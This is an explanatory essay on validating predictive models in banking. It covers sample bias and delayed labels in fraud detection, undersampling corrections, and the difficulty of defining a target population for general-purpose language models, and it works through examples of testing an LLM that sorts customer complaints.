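| Investigators' and delayed labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every recent payment, labelled at once (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, pooled in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

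The investigators' cases resemble the day's payments least, and the model trained only on them was the worst at ranking all payments. It was still better at filling the list of 100 than a model trained with perfect, up-to-date labels for every payment. The bank acts only on the top of the ranking, where the model needs to distinguish frauds from genuine payments that look like fraud. A sample can therefore suit the model's use even if it doesn't resemble the population.

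Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for the selection with importance weights, but the number of fraudulent cards found fell from 32 to 26. They attribute the drop to the weights, which give the least influence to the payments most likely to be fraud. The weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may explain part of the drop.

The harm from checking only the highest-ranked cases builds up over time. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and update the model with the results. They prove that the insurer can use the ordinary updating formula as if it had picked claims at random, because the choice depends only on what it already knows. But the insurer still needs to investigate varied claims. If it investigates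 only large ones, it will not discover that one repair garage is inventing small ones. In their simulations, investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability could fail to find the true pattern however many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, appeared to find it.

A validator could ask for some of each day's checks to be chosen in that way. Random checks would be wasteful, since at a fraud rate of 0.2% an investigator would make about 500 calls to find one fraud. Investigators may resist even the proportional version, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought they would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. If investigators do resist, the validator should at least test the model on all approved payments once their labels have arrived, rather than on the investigators'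 cases.

### Reports that arrive late

How long a fraud label takes to arrive depends on its source. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. This took less than a day for 30% of cards and at most a week to ten days for a large majority, which is why many studies assume a delay of about a week.

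Formal fraud reports take much longer. They include chargebacks, in which the customer's bank reverses a payment. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for payments that Ant International handled in April and May 2026.

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

The shares are of all reports received by 26 October, so the true delays are slightly longer.

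At that speed, the bank in the example would know of 13,100 of its 20,000 frauds after 30 days. It would count the other 6,900 as genuine and measure a fraud rate of 0.13% instead of 0.20%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from harmless delay. If the timing of labels is unrelated to the model or the outcome, an estimate from the labels received so far is only out of date. Here the missing labels are all frauds, so the estimate is also biased, and any of the 6,900 that a model correctly flags would count as a false alarm.

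Dividing 13,100 by 0.655 recovers the total of 20,000 if customers still complain as quickly as they used to. This calculation doesn't show which payments were the missing frauds, so it can't correct the labels the model learns from. The validator has to end the test window early enough for the reports to arrive. If reports were delayed as they were at Ant, a validator working on 1 December 2026 would have at least 95% of the reports for payments made up to 28 August. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more. The eBay test described above ran to the end of July and used labels collected up to 1 September, so its July figures are less certain than its April figures.

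The training data need the same care. To imitate real use, the builders can train only on labels that had arrived by the date the model would have gone live. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) followed this rule in a replay of nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with labels delayed by two weeks. The eighth week had 235 frauds, 206 of them from one coordinated attack. A conventional model that Coinbase's researchers retrained during the replay caught only 9 percentage points more of the attack than one they never retrained, because its latest labels were older than the attack. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 points more, without seeing a labelled example. Two weeks is short by Ant's standards, so retraining could help even less elsewhere.

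As with loans, waiting for better labels means testing on older data, and no statistical method removes this trade-off. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone cannot establish an upper bound on the fraud rate among today's automatically approved payments, because everything the bank has observed is consistent with all or none of them being fraudulent. To get an upper bound, the bank has to assume a limit on how fast the rate can change.

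Deng's procedure audits random payments and adds an allowance for the age of the results. Suppose the bank wants to keep fraud among these payments below 1% and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. If the audited payments are four months old on average, the audits have to show a rate below 0.6%. For a single test at 95% confidence, that takes 498 audits that find no fraud, compared with 299 if the results were fresh. If the payments are ten months old on average, no number of audits is enough, because the allowance alone reaches 1%. The allowance is a judgement, but the bank has to state it in advance, and a validator can challenge it.

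### Discarding genuine payments on purpose

Builders of fraud models also deliberately make their samples unrepresentative. With 499 genuine payments for every fraud, most of the data add computing time but little information, so they keep all the frauds and a random fraction of the genuine payments, which is called undersampling. If the bank keeps its 20,000 frauds and 1% of its 9,980,000 genuine payments, it has 119,800 cases, of which 16.7% are fraudulent. A population stability index (PSI) calculated on the shares of fraudulent and genuine payments would be 0.76, about three times the level at which validators consider rebuilding a model.

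Discarding most of the genuine payments loses little precision because frauds are scarce. If amounts vary equally among frauds and genuine payments, discarding almost 99% of the data increases the margin of error for the difference between their averages by only about 9%.

The model's scores are now far too high, but the error has a known size. Let *p* be the true probability that a payment is fraudulent, *s* the model's score and β the share of genuine payments kept. Undersampling leaves the number of frauds unchanged and multiplies the number of genuine payments by β, so the odds of fraud in the sample are

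*s* / (1 − *s*) = *p* / (β(1 − *p*))

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = β*s* / (β*s* − *s* + 1)

With β = 0.01, the correction is large:

| Score (*s*) | Probability of fraud (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.7% |

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed how undersampling biases a model's probabilities, and later researchers have widely used the correction for this bias. The correction matters whenever a bank weighs the expected cost of approving a payment against that of blocking it. Suppose a model gives a $200 payment a fraud probability of 0.5, and turning away a genuine customer costs the bank $10. Without the correction, the expected loss is $100 from approving the payment and $5 from blocking it. If the correction lowers the probability to about 0.01, the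 expected losses become about $2 and $10, and the bank should approve the payment. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a company that acts on the riskiest 0.5% of payments, as Ant does, does not need it.

Test results from undersampled data also need adjusting. Suppose a model flags 80% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. In the undersampled data, it flags 16,000 frauds and 998 genuine payments, so 94% of its alerts are correct. Among all the approved payments, it flags the same 16,000 frauds and 99,800 genuine payments, so 14% of its alerts are correct. Han and colleagues trained one of their models on data in which 65% of payments were fraudulent, but weighted each test case by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample, which restores the real proportions. The Coinbase test set contained every known fraud but only some of the genuine payments, and Coinbase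 does not disclose what fraction. Its validators can correct for this, but outsiders can't work out how many false alarms the system would raise.

The correction formula assumes that the model estimates probabilities correctly within the undersampled data, and not every model does. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found the formula unsuitable for random forests. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that it does correct for undersampling in tree-based models, but not for SMOTE. SMOTE creates synthetic frauds by interpolating between real ones, which changes what the frauds look like as well as how many there are.

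Platt's scaling, a common alternative, fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against applying it to undersampled models without thought. Since the findings on random forests conflict, a validator should check either method by comparing the corrected probabilities with actual fraud rates in a held-out set of payments that has not been undersampled.

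Undersampling is sound because every genuine payment had the same known, nonzero chance of staying in the sample. Weighting cannot make up for the missing labels on blocked payments, even though the bank knows exactly which payments it blocked, because they had no chance of getting a label.

### Fraudsters who react to the model

Fraudsters can test a model with small payments and change whatever gets them blocked, whereas most loan applicants don't know how a scorecard works, and few could change their credit history if they did. Researchers call this response to a model performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains as a change in the data observed after a model's launch, caused by the model itself.

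*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) simulates a simple form of this adaptation, based on spam. Honest senders behave as before, while spammers shift each of their characteristics away from what the model penalises, in proportion to the weight the model gives it. In the same way, fraudsters would move towards smaller payments if a fraud model relied heavily on the payment amount.

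Before launch, the validator can check whether the frauds in the development sample resemble last month's, but last month's fraudsters were trying to get past the old model. The bank can't collect a sample of fraud against the new model until that model is in use.

The comparison remains useful for genuine customers, who make 99.8% of the approved payments and have little reason to react. It can show whether the bank should expect more false alarms. But a measure calculated over all payments will hardly change when fraudsters change their methods, because only 0.2% of the payments are fraudulent. In Solozobov's simulations on about 590,000 payments, monitoring the payments' characteristics detected every covariate shift but missed concept shifts that left those characteristics unchanged. The validator therefore has to wait for the labels and compare frauds with frauds.

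Blocking a type of fraud also removes it from the labelled data, so a model retrained on recent payments may learn that the pattern is harmless. Tan and colleagues guard against this by dropping a blocking rule only if recent evidence clearly counts against it and it also fails its original acceptance test on older data. The payments let through at random serve the same purpose.

Old fraud data can remain useful even as fraud changes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that labels arrived after a delay of 15 days. Over ten months of 2014–2015, a classifier trained once and never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checked, while one retrained every day on the delayed labels found 24. The gap was wider in the shorter 2013 data, where the classifier that was never updated found 20 and the retrained one found 24. The Coinbase attack shows that a sudden change can matter far more than these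 averages suggest.

Running the new model silently beside the old one tests its scores on current payments, but fraudsters can't react to the new model until it starts blocking payments. A live trial, in which it does block them, is more realistic. Ant compared its new system with the old one on payments to small merchants, and Han and colleagues estimate that chargebacks were 28% lower with the new system, with an approximate range of 11% to 42%. The trial could still overstate the benefit if fraudsters blocked by the new system tried again and reached the old one, because the resulting losses would count against the old system. A validator might reasonably approve a fraud model for a few months at a time, provided the bank keeps letting some randomly chosen payments through and repeats the test as each month's labels arrive.

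## Why a general-purpose model has no population to be compared with

A bank's fraud model has a target population, the card payments that pass through the bank, even though fraudsters adapt to the model. The validator knows what a payment is, what the bank records about it and what counts as fraud. Comparing development data with a target population requires five things: a stated use, a way to tell which cases are in scope, characteristics that mean the same in both groups, an outcome that someone can eventually observe, and a period. When a developer releases a large language model, each is either missing or in a form that the comparison can't use.

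### What the scorecard has and the language model lacks

The invented bank uses its scorecard only to rank applicants for personal loans of $2,000 to $25,000. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider sells it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that people can use such models for lending decisions, children's stories, legal documents and computer code. The same behaviour can be a fault in one use and not in another, since inventing details is part of writing a story but an error in a summary of a bank statement. Without a stated use, nobody can say in which respects the training data should resemble the cases the model will handle.

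The bank also has a list of its cases, because its systems record everyone who applies. For a language model, the nearest thing to a case is a request, but it is unclear where one request ends and the next begins. A request may be a five-word question, a 300-page file with an instruction, or a message that makes sense only with the nineteen before it. Suppose 99 of 100 conversations are single questions and the other is a programming job that takes 400 calls to the model. Programming then makes up 1% of conversations and about 80% of calls. Both figures are correct, so a validator has to decide whether to count conversations or calls before comparing anything.

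A bank can compare the incomes of borrowers in 2024 and applicants in 2026 because income means much the same for both groups. A request to a general-purpose model is free text, so a reviewer has to decide which characteristics to record, such as topic, language, length or difficulty. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features. Which features are relevant also depends on the use. For a tool that summarises bank statements, they might include the layout of the tables and the number of accounts, neither of which matters to a student learning chemistry.

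The outcome of a loan is repayment or default within 24 months. For training text, the outcome is the next word, and developers can test whether a model predicts it on text they have set aside, just as a bank tests a scorecard on held-out loans. But a loan officer who asks for a summary needs it to include every debt, and a model can be excellent at predicting text without doing that reliably. Software can check the outcome of some requests, such as whether a program runs, but a request for career advice may never have an outcome to check.

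The scorecard's data cover applications from one year and the 24 months that followed. A language model's training text can span centuries, and the only clear date is the day the developer stopped collecting it. The period of use is also hard to define, because people's requests change as models improve. People rarely give a model a long programming job until models can finish such jobs, so requests to an older model don't reliably predict what its successor will receive.

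### Documents, graded answers and requests

A validator can put past loans and new applications in one table because they have the same form, but a language model's training data and the requests it receives do not. Developers first train the model to predict missing or following words in a huge collection of documents, then train it on example answers and on answers that people or software have graded. A company that uses the model may then fine-tune it, or train it further on the company's own examples. Wang and colleagues point out that the company can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and that the developer need not know how the company plans to use it.

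The graded answers are closer to a development sample than the documents are, because each has a grade. But developers choose the tasks being graded to teach the model certain behaviour, so the mix is deliberately unbalanced, like the undersampled data used to build a fraud model. The correction for undersampling works here only if the developer drew the tasks at known rates from the requests the model will receive.

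The tests described earlier give useless results when the units differ. A classifier would probably separate training documents from user requests almost perfectly, because an encyclopedia article doesn't look like a request to shorten an email. The AUC would be close to 1.0 whether the language model was good or bad. Comparing topics would avoid this problem but could miss real differences. If 2% of the documents and 2% of the requests concerned personal finance, the PSI for that topic would be zero, even if those documents were all news reports about interest rates and those requests were all bank statements to summarise.

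Fine-tuning is a partial exception. If the bank fine-tunes a model on 5,000 past statements with approved summaries, a validator can compare those statements with this month's. But this comparison covers only the last stage of training, and the model's ability to read statements comes mostly from earlier stages. Wang and colleagues therefore count a fine-tuned model as general-purpose even when a company has adapted it to a single prediction task.

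### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that a general-purpose model's data cannot be compared with its target population, they may mean any of four things, each with a different remedy.

| Claim | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The target population is undefined | Someone chooses a use, or a list of uses with a weight for each |
| The population exists, but nobody knows it in advance | The provider samples real requests after launch |
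| The developer has not disclosed the training data | The developer publishes the data or lets a reviewer inspect them in confidence |
| Resemblance is measurable but says little about performance | The validator tests performance directly |

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formal version of the claim that the population is undefined. Leaving aside limits on computing and other resources, Majumdar measures the generality of a system *A* as

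G(*A*) = E[Π(τ, *A*)]

where τ is a task drawn from a stated distribution, Π is the system's score on that task and E is the average over the distribution. Without the distribution there is no average. Suppose one model scores 95 on drafting letters and 60 on reading statements, while another scores 80 on both. If 90% of the tasks are letters, the first model wins by 91.5 to 80. If 90% are statements, it loses by 63.5 to 80.

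Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as general. If the change only replaces a few tasks, its effect on the system's average score is small. On a scale from 0 to 100, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most one point, so only a system within a point of the pass mark could fail as a result. Slightly rewording every task could lower the average much more.

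Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators can measure generality as the breadth and reliability of performance across many tasks. The two positions are closer than they look, because measuring breadth still requires a list of tasks. Evaluators can still compare some models without agreeing on how to weight those tasks. If one model beats another on every task in the list, it has the higher average whatever the weights.

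The requests a model receives in service form a definite population, but nobody has them before launch. Statisticians can draw a random sample from a population they know nothing about and still calculate how far their estimates are likely to be wrong. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample justifies an inference about characteristics that nobody can check. Before launch, nobody can draw a random sample of requests, because people haven't made them yet. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)* states that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. This is too strong as a general rule, but it holds for a model that hasn't launched.

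A provider with an established product can use last year's requests as a stand-in for the population, as a bank does with last year's applicants. Not knowing the population is therefore a stronger objection for a new kind of product than for a new version of an old one. After launch, the provider can check the stand-in against real use. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in service.

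Secrecy about training data is in principle the easiest of the four obstacles to remove, because the developer could disclose the data at any time. For the bank's tool, disclosure would answer some useful questions, such as whether the training text contained any bank statements in Spanish, or the questions that the developer later used as a test. But the validator would still need something to compare the text with. Wang and colleagues criticise New Mexico's House Bill 60 on similar grounds. The bill calls for disclosure of the sources or owners of datasets and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. Those terms suit a scorecard with 12 listed characteristics better than a language model.

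If the resemblance between the training data and the cases where a model is used is a poor predictor of performance, a validator with good direct tests can do without the training data. Whether resemblance predicts performance is an empirical question about how these models generalise. Someone still has to decide which cases a direct test includes, so the question of representativeness moves from the training data to the test set.

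### What "representative" can mean without a known population

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the uses of "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six meanings Kruskal and Mosteller found. The right-hand column applies each meaning to a language model.

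| Meaning | Applied to a language model's training text |
|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | The developer calls the text representative and gives no reason |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing favoured some kinds of writing over others |
| Miniature of the population | Each kind of task has the same share in training as in use |
| Typical or ideal cases | The text contains a good example of each kind of task |
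| Coverage | The text contains every relevant kind of case, in any proportion |
| A vague term that the writer makes precise later | The developer explains how it collected and filtered the text |

Kruskal and Mosteller preferred the last usage, in which the writer then describes the sampling method. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want writers to state the population and the purpose as well.

Bank validators test for two of these meanings. They use the PSI to check whether the development sample is a miniature of the target population, and the European guidelines' comparison of ranges to check coverage. A developer can aim for coverage before launch because it requires only a list of the kinds of case, whereas a miniature also requires each kind's share in actual use.

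Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard stress that the two aims conflict. Suppose a bank collects 400 statements to test its summarising tool and wants to include four kinds of customer.

| Customer | Share of applicants | Test statements | Summaries with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 70% | 100 | 2 |
| Self-employed | 15% | 100 | 6 |
| Retired | 10% | 100 | 4 |
| Statement in a foreign language | 5% | 100 | 20 |

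They suggest Shannon entropy as one measure of coverage, −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is each kind's share of the sample. It is highest when the shares are equal. The bank's test set scores 1.39, the maximum for four kinds, while a set with the applicants' shares would score 0.91. Yet the PSI between the bank's test set and its applicants is 0.97, nearly four times the level at which a validator would consider rebuilding a scorecard.

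The even test set is the better choice because a 400-statement sample that matched the mix of applicants would contain only 20 foreign-language statements, too few to measure the tool's worst weakness precisely. The bank should weight the results by the shares of applicants, which gives an error rate of 3.7%, rather than quote the raw rate of 8%. A developer who doesn't know those shares can report the four separate rates but can't calculate the overall one.

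Builders of AI datasets have mostly chosen coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Two-thirds of the papers relied on coverage, 18% on the idea of a miniature, and some on both. Twelve papers gave no support for the claim that their data were representative.

No sample can represent everything at once, though a general-purpose model might seem to need one that does. Chasalow and Levy trace the hope for such a sample, which people could reuse for any purpose, to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who in 1897 compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents. They explain that the sample would have to match its population on every combination of variables, including those nobody has thought to check. Someone therefore has to choose the population and decide which variables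 matter. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" can rarely be used on its own. A developer who claims coverage should therefore publish a list of what is covered, so that a bank can see whether its own kind of case is on it.

### Benchmarks as substitutes for a population

Developers report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Even a broad benchmark covers only some tasks, though its score can look like a measure of how well the model would do at anything. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such a benchmark to a museum in a children's story that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots or tall things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

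Their examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licensing. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Models have improved greatly since then, but higher scores do not make the choice of tasks less arbitrary.

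Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17% used any random sampling to choose their tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever data were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. This limitation matters for work with bank statements, which contain many numbers that are awkward to calculate with.

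Random sampling would help only if the evaluator also said what the sample was drawn from. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a publication on evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the score on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is the expected score on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model that always gives the same answers gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 200 questions were drawn at random from the wider set, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%.

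That wider range still concerns only questions like those in the benchmark, just as held-out loans cover only accepted borrowers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power (2025)* states that a fixed benchmark cannot represent all the ways people use a language model.

Adding questions does not remove this limit, and it may not even settle which model is better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks for agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold than another, so a ranking can depend on which scaffolds the evaluators happened to use. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly reliable ranking of models, the reliability with unlimited tasks is

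*V* / (*V* + *W* / *n*)

where *V* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If *V* and *W* are equal and there are two scaffolds, the reliability can never exceed 0.67. In the main dataset, which had two or three scaffolds per benchmark, unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most about 0.10.

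Adding variety was much more useful than adding more tasks of the same kind. For ranking models across diverse tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A more varied set of tasks is therefore a better guide to real-world performance than a larger set of similar ones. Raji and colleagues say that adding more kinds of task is no solution, and they are right that no set can cover everything. Hardy and colleagues also caution that a benchmark whose results carry over to new tasks of the same kind does not necessarily represent all real-world uses.

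Without a population, evaluators could test underlying abilities, such as reasoning, and assume that these carry over to any use. This works only if the tests measure what they are meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, which could mean that some are invalid or that they define the concept in different ways. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers of commercial models often report no bias test besides BBQ, so a bank worried about discrimination in lending would learn little from their results.

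Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. That weakens the claim that these benchmarks measure separate abilities, but it also gives a bank less reason to worry about whether they represent its target population. If models rank in much the same order on most capability tests, a bank can choose between them without a perfectly representative sample of its own requests, though it would still need one to estimate how many errors the chosen model will make.

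### Usage policies, changing applicants and generic credit scores

A provider's usage policy gives a language model a stated scope but does not define its target population. A typical policy forbids certain uses, such as fraud or making weapons, and allows nearly everything else. It resembles the bank's fixed rule against lending to undischarged bankrupts, which narrows the target population without describing the people who remain in it. But bankrupts never reach the scorecard, whereas forbidden requests still reach a language model, which is supposed to refuse them, so they belong in the population for a safety test. A policy that allowed only one use would come much closer to defining a population, but the provider would then be selling a specialised product.

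Another reply is that bank populations are not fixed either. Chasalow and Levy quote David Hand, one of the statisticians who doubted reject inference, on the assumption that the data used to design a model come from the same distribution as future cases. Hand thought it was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". This reply works well against the objection that a language model's population is unknown in advance, since banks have the same problem and monitor for it, but it doesn't answer the objection that the population is undefined. When a bank's applicants change, the bank still collects their income and still defines default as 90 days behind, so it can measure the change. When a company starts using a language model for contracts instead of bank statements, the relevant characteristics and what counts as an error change too.

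Generic credit scores are a more serious challenge. FICO builds a score from the credit files of consumers across the country, and thousands of lenders use it for credit cards, car loans and mortgages. FICO does not know who will apply to each lender, and no lender's applicants match the national population. If this arrangement is acceptable, a bank might also reasonably rely on a language model built for no particular population.

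A developer can build for a broad population without knowing every user's population, and each user can check the product on its own cases. Regulation B applies this principle to borrowed scorecards. A bank could likewise test a language model for each use.

A generic credit score is general only in that many lenders can use it. Every consumer in its population has a credit file in a standard format, every lender wants to predict missed payments, and the outcome is known within a couple of years. FICO can therefore compare its sample with the national population of credit files, and a lender can compare that population with its own applicants. A language model has no equivalent of the standard file or the shared outcome, so its developer and users can't make these comparisons.

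Lenders also use a generic credit score without altering its formula, though they may choose their own cutoff. A company that adopts a language model writes its own instructions, connects its own documents and may fine-tune the model. Wang and colleagues note that such changes can make the same model behave very differently on what seems to be the same task. Another bank's good results with the same model are therefore weaker evidence than another lender's good results with the same credit score.

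Generic scores also become less trustworthy as their uses spread. Some landlords use credit scores to screen tenants, although a record of repaying cards and loans is only indirect evidence of whether someone will pay rent. A validator working for a landlord would want to compare past tenants' scores with their rent records. The score's success with thousands of lenders would not be enough, because none of those lenders was trying to predict unpaid rent.

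## The view that representativeness should be tested for each use

A bank can test a language model on its own cases without knowing how the developer built it, just as a landlord can test a credit score. The model has no target population until the bank gives it a task. If the task is to sort customers' complaints, the bank can list the complaints, define a correct answer and choose the months to study. On this view, the validator should ask whether the evaluation sample (the cases on which the bank tests the model) represents that task, which matters much more than whether the training data do.

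The best argument for this view comes from sampling theory. If a validator draws 600 complaints at random from all those the bank received last month, and the model sorts 93% of them correctly, then its accuracy on the whole month's complaints is about 93%, give or take 2 points. This calculation requires no assumption about how the model works or what data its developer trained it on. Comparing the training data with the target population gives only indirect evidence of how many errors a model will make. Lenders need that indirect evidence because repayment takes two years to observe, whereas an experienced employee can sort a complaint in a few minutes.

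There is also a practical reason to test each use. *Control 3.8a*, a practitioner's guide to governing Microsoft's Copilot assistant in financial firms, points out that a firm cannot inspect the model's training data or fine-tuning, which makes much of traditional validation impossible. The guide recommends limiting the model's uses, monitoring its outputs and investigating the vendor instead.

### Sorting complaints

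Suppose the invented bank receives 10,000 complaints a month. A language model assigns each complaint one of twelve causes, such as a disputed fee or a delayed payment, and the bank sends the complaint to the team that handles that cause. The bank knows from the customer's account which product the complaint concerns.

| Product | Model's accuracy | Share of test set | Share of complaints at launch | Share a year later |
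|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 95% | One third | 80% | 50% |
| Mortgages | 90% | One third | 15% | 20% |
| Small business | 70% | One third | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **85%** | **93%** | **86.5%** |

Each overall figure is the average of the three accuracies, weighted by the shares in that column. At launch, for example, it is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 93%.

If the bank requires 90% accuracy, a validator who relies on the raw test result will reject a model that is accurate enough. A year later, after the bank has bought a small-business lender, the model is no longer accurate enough, although its accuracy for each product hasn't changed. It now makes 1,350 errors a month instead of 700, and 900 of the 1,350 concern small businesses.

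The bank can work out in advance how much change it can accept. If mortgages stay at 15% of complaints, overall accuracy falls below 90% once small businesses make up more than 17%. The PSI for the product mix would then be only 0.17, which by custom calls for investigation rather than rebuilding. A limit derived from the model's accuracy is more useful than the customary thresholds because it marks the point at which the model is no longer accurate enough for the job.

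An overall figure of 93% also does not show that three in ten small-business complaints go to the wrong team from the first day. The bank should therefore also set a minimum for each product. With a minimum of 80%, it could use the model for cards and mortgages at launch and have staff sort the small-business complaints.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The validator first needs a complete list of the complaints the model will receive, including letters and phone call transcripts if the model will read them. Complaints with a recorded cause are convenient to use but may be a biased sample. If staff record a cause only when they escalate a complaint, the file leaves out the easy cases, much as a loan file leaves out rejected applicants.

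The next choice is how many complaints to draw for each product. The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for two test sets of 600 complaints.

| Test set | Overall accuracy, mix at launch | Overall accuracy, later mix | Small-business accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from each product | ±2.5 | ±2.6 | ±6.4 |
| 480 cards, 90 mortgages, 30 small business | ±2.0 | ±5.2 | ±16 |

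The set that copies the mix at launch is slightly more precise at launch but much less precise when the mix changes, because 30 small-business complaints then represent 30% of the work. A set with equal numbers from each group loses little precision at launch and remains useful later, so it is the better choice for a bank that expects its business to change. The validator must then weight the results by each group's real share of the work.

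Some important complaints are too rare for either set. If 0.6% of complaints allege discrimination, a random 600 will contain about three or four. The bank can search for likely ones and read them all, as long as it also samples the rest. Suppose a keyword search finds 200 complaints, of which 40 allege discrimination, and staff read a random 400 of the other 9,800 and find one more. Each of those 400 represents 24.5 complaints, so the estimated total is about 65, and the search may have missed more than a third of them. An estimate based on one complaint is very rough, but without the random sample the bank would have no evidence that the search missed any.

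Two employees should then label each complaint separately, without seeing the model's answer, since people who see a plausible answer may accept it without checking. If experienced staff agree on only 85% of small-business complaints, some of the model's apparent errors come from unclear definitions of the complaint causes, and the bank could reduce those errors by rewriting the definitions.

The validator also has to keep the sample away from the people who write the model's instructions. If they reword the instructions until the model passes, the sample becomes development data, and the test result will be better than the model's performance on new complaints.

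### Keeping the sample current

The bank can update the weights every month without labelling anything, because it knows the product for each complaint. But new weights correct only for changes in the mix. If small businesses start complaining about a new payment service that the model handles badly, its accuracy on small-business complaints might fall from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy under the later mix would be 80.5%, while the old test results, correctly reweighted, would still give 86.5%.

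The validator therefore needs new labels too. Each month it could add 50 randomly drawn complaints, divided about equally among the products, and drop the oldest 50, so that the whole set of 600 is replaced every year. After three months the bank would have about 50 new small-business complaints, probably enough to detect a fall of 20 points. It would probably miss a fall of 5 points even after a year. Drawing more complaints from the product that worries the bank most would help it detect smaller falls there.

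### How bank validators test generated text

Complaints can be sorted into a short list of categories, but when a model writes a reply to a customer, many different replies can be acceptable, and reading hundreds of them is slow. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), Sudjianto, a former head of model risk at Wells Fargo, and colleagues proposed a partly automated method for testing systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, such as a bank's policies.

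Their method uses stratified sampling to generate test questions automatically, and scores the answers by how close they are in meaning to the source text and the question. People grade some of the answers, and the validators use these grades to convert the automatic scores into estimates of human judgement. They then look for groups of questions the system answers badly, and test the system with reworded, hostile and off-topic questions.

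Generating test questions from documents makes broad testing practical, but the questions reflect what the documents cover rather than what customers ask. If a bank has 300 pages on mortgages and 30 on cards, a sample of pages will produce mostly mortgage questions, even if 80% of customers ask about cards. The test will also omit questions the documents don't answer, which are the ones most likely to lead a model to make something up. Real customer questions should therefore determine how much weight each topic gets and supply some of the test cases.

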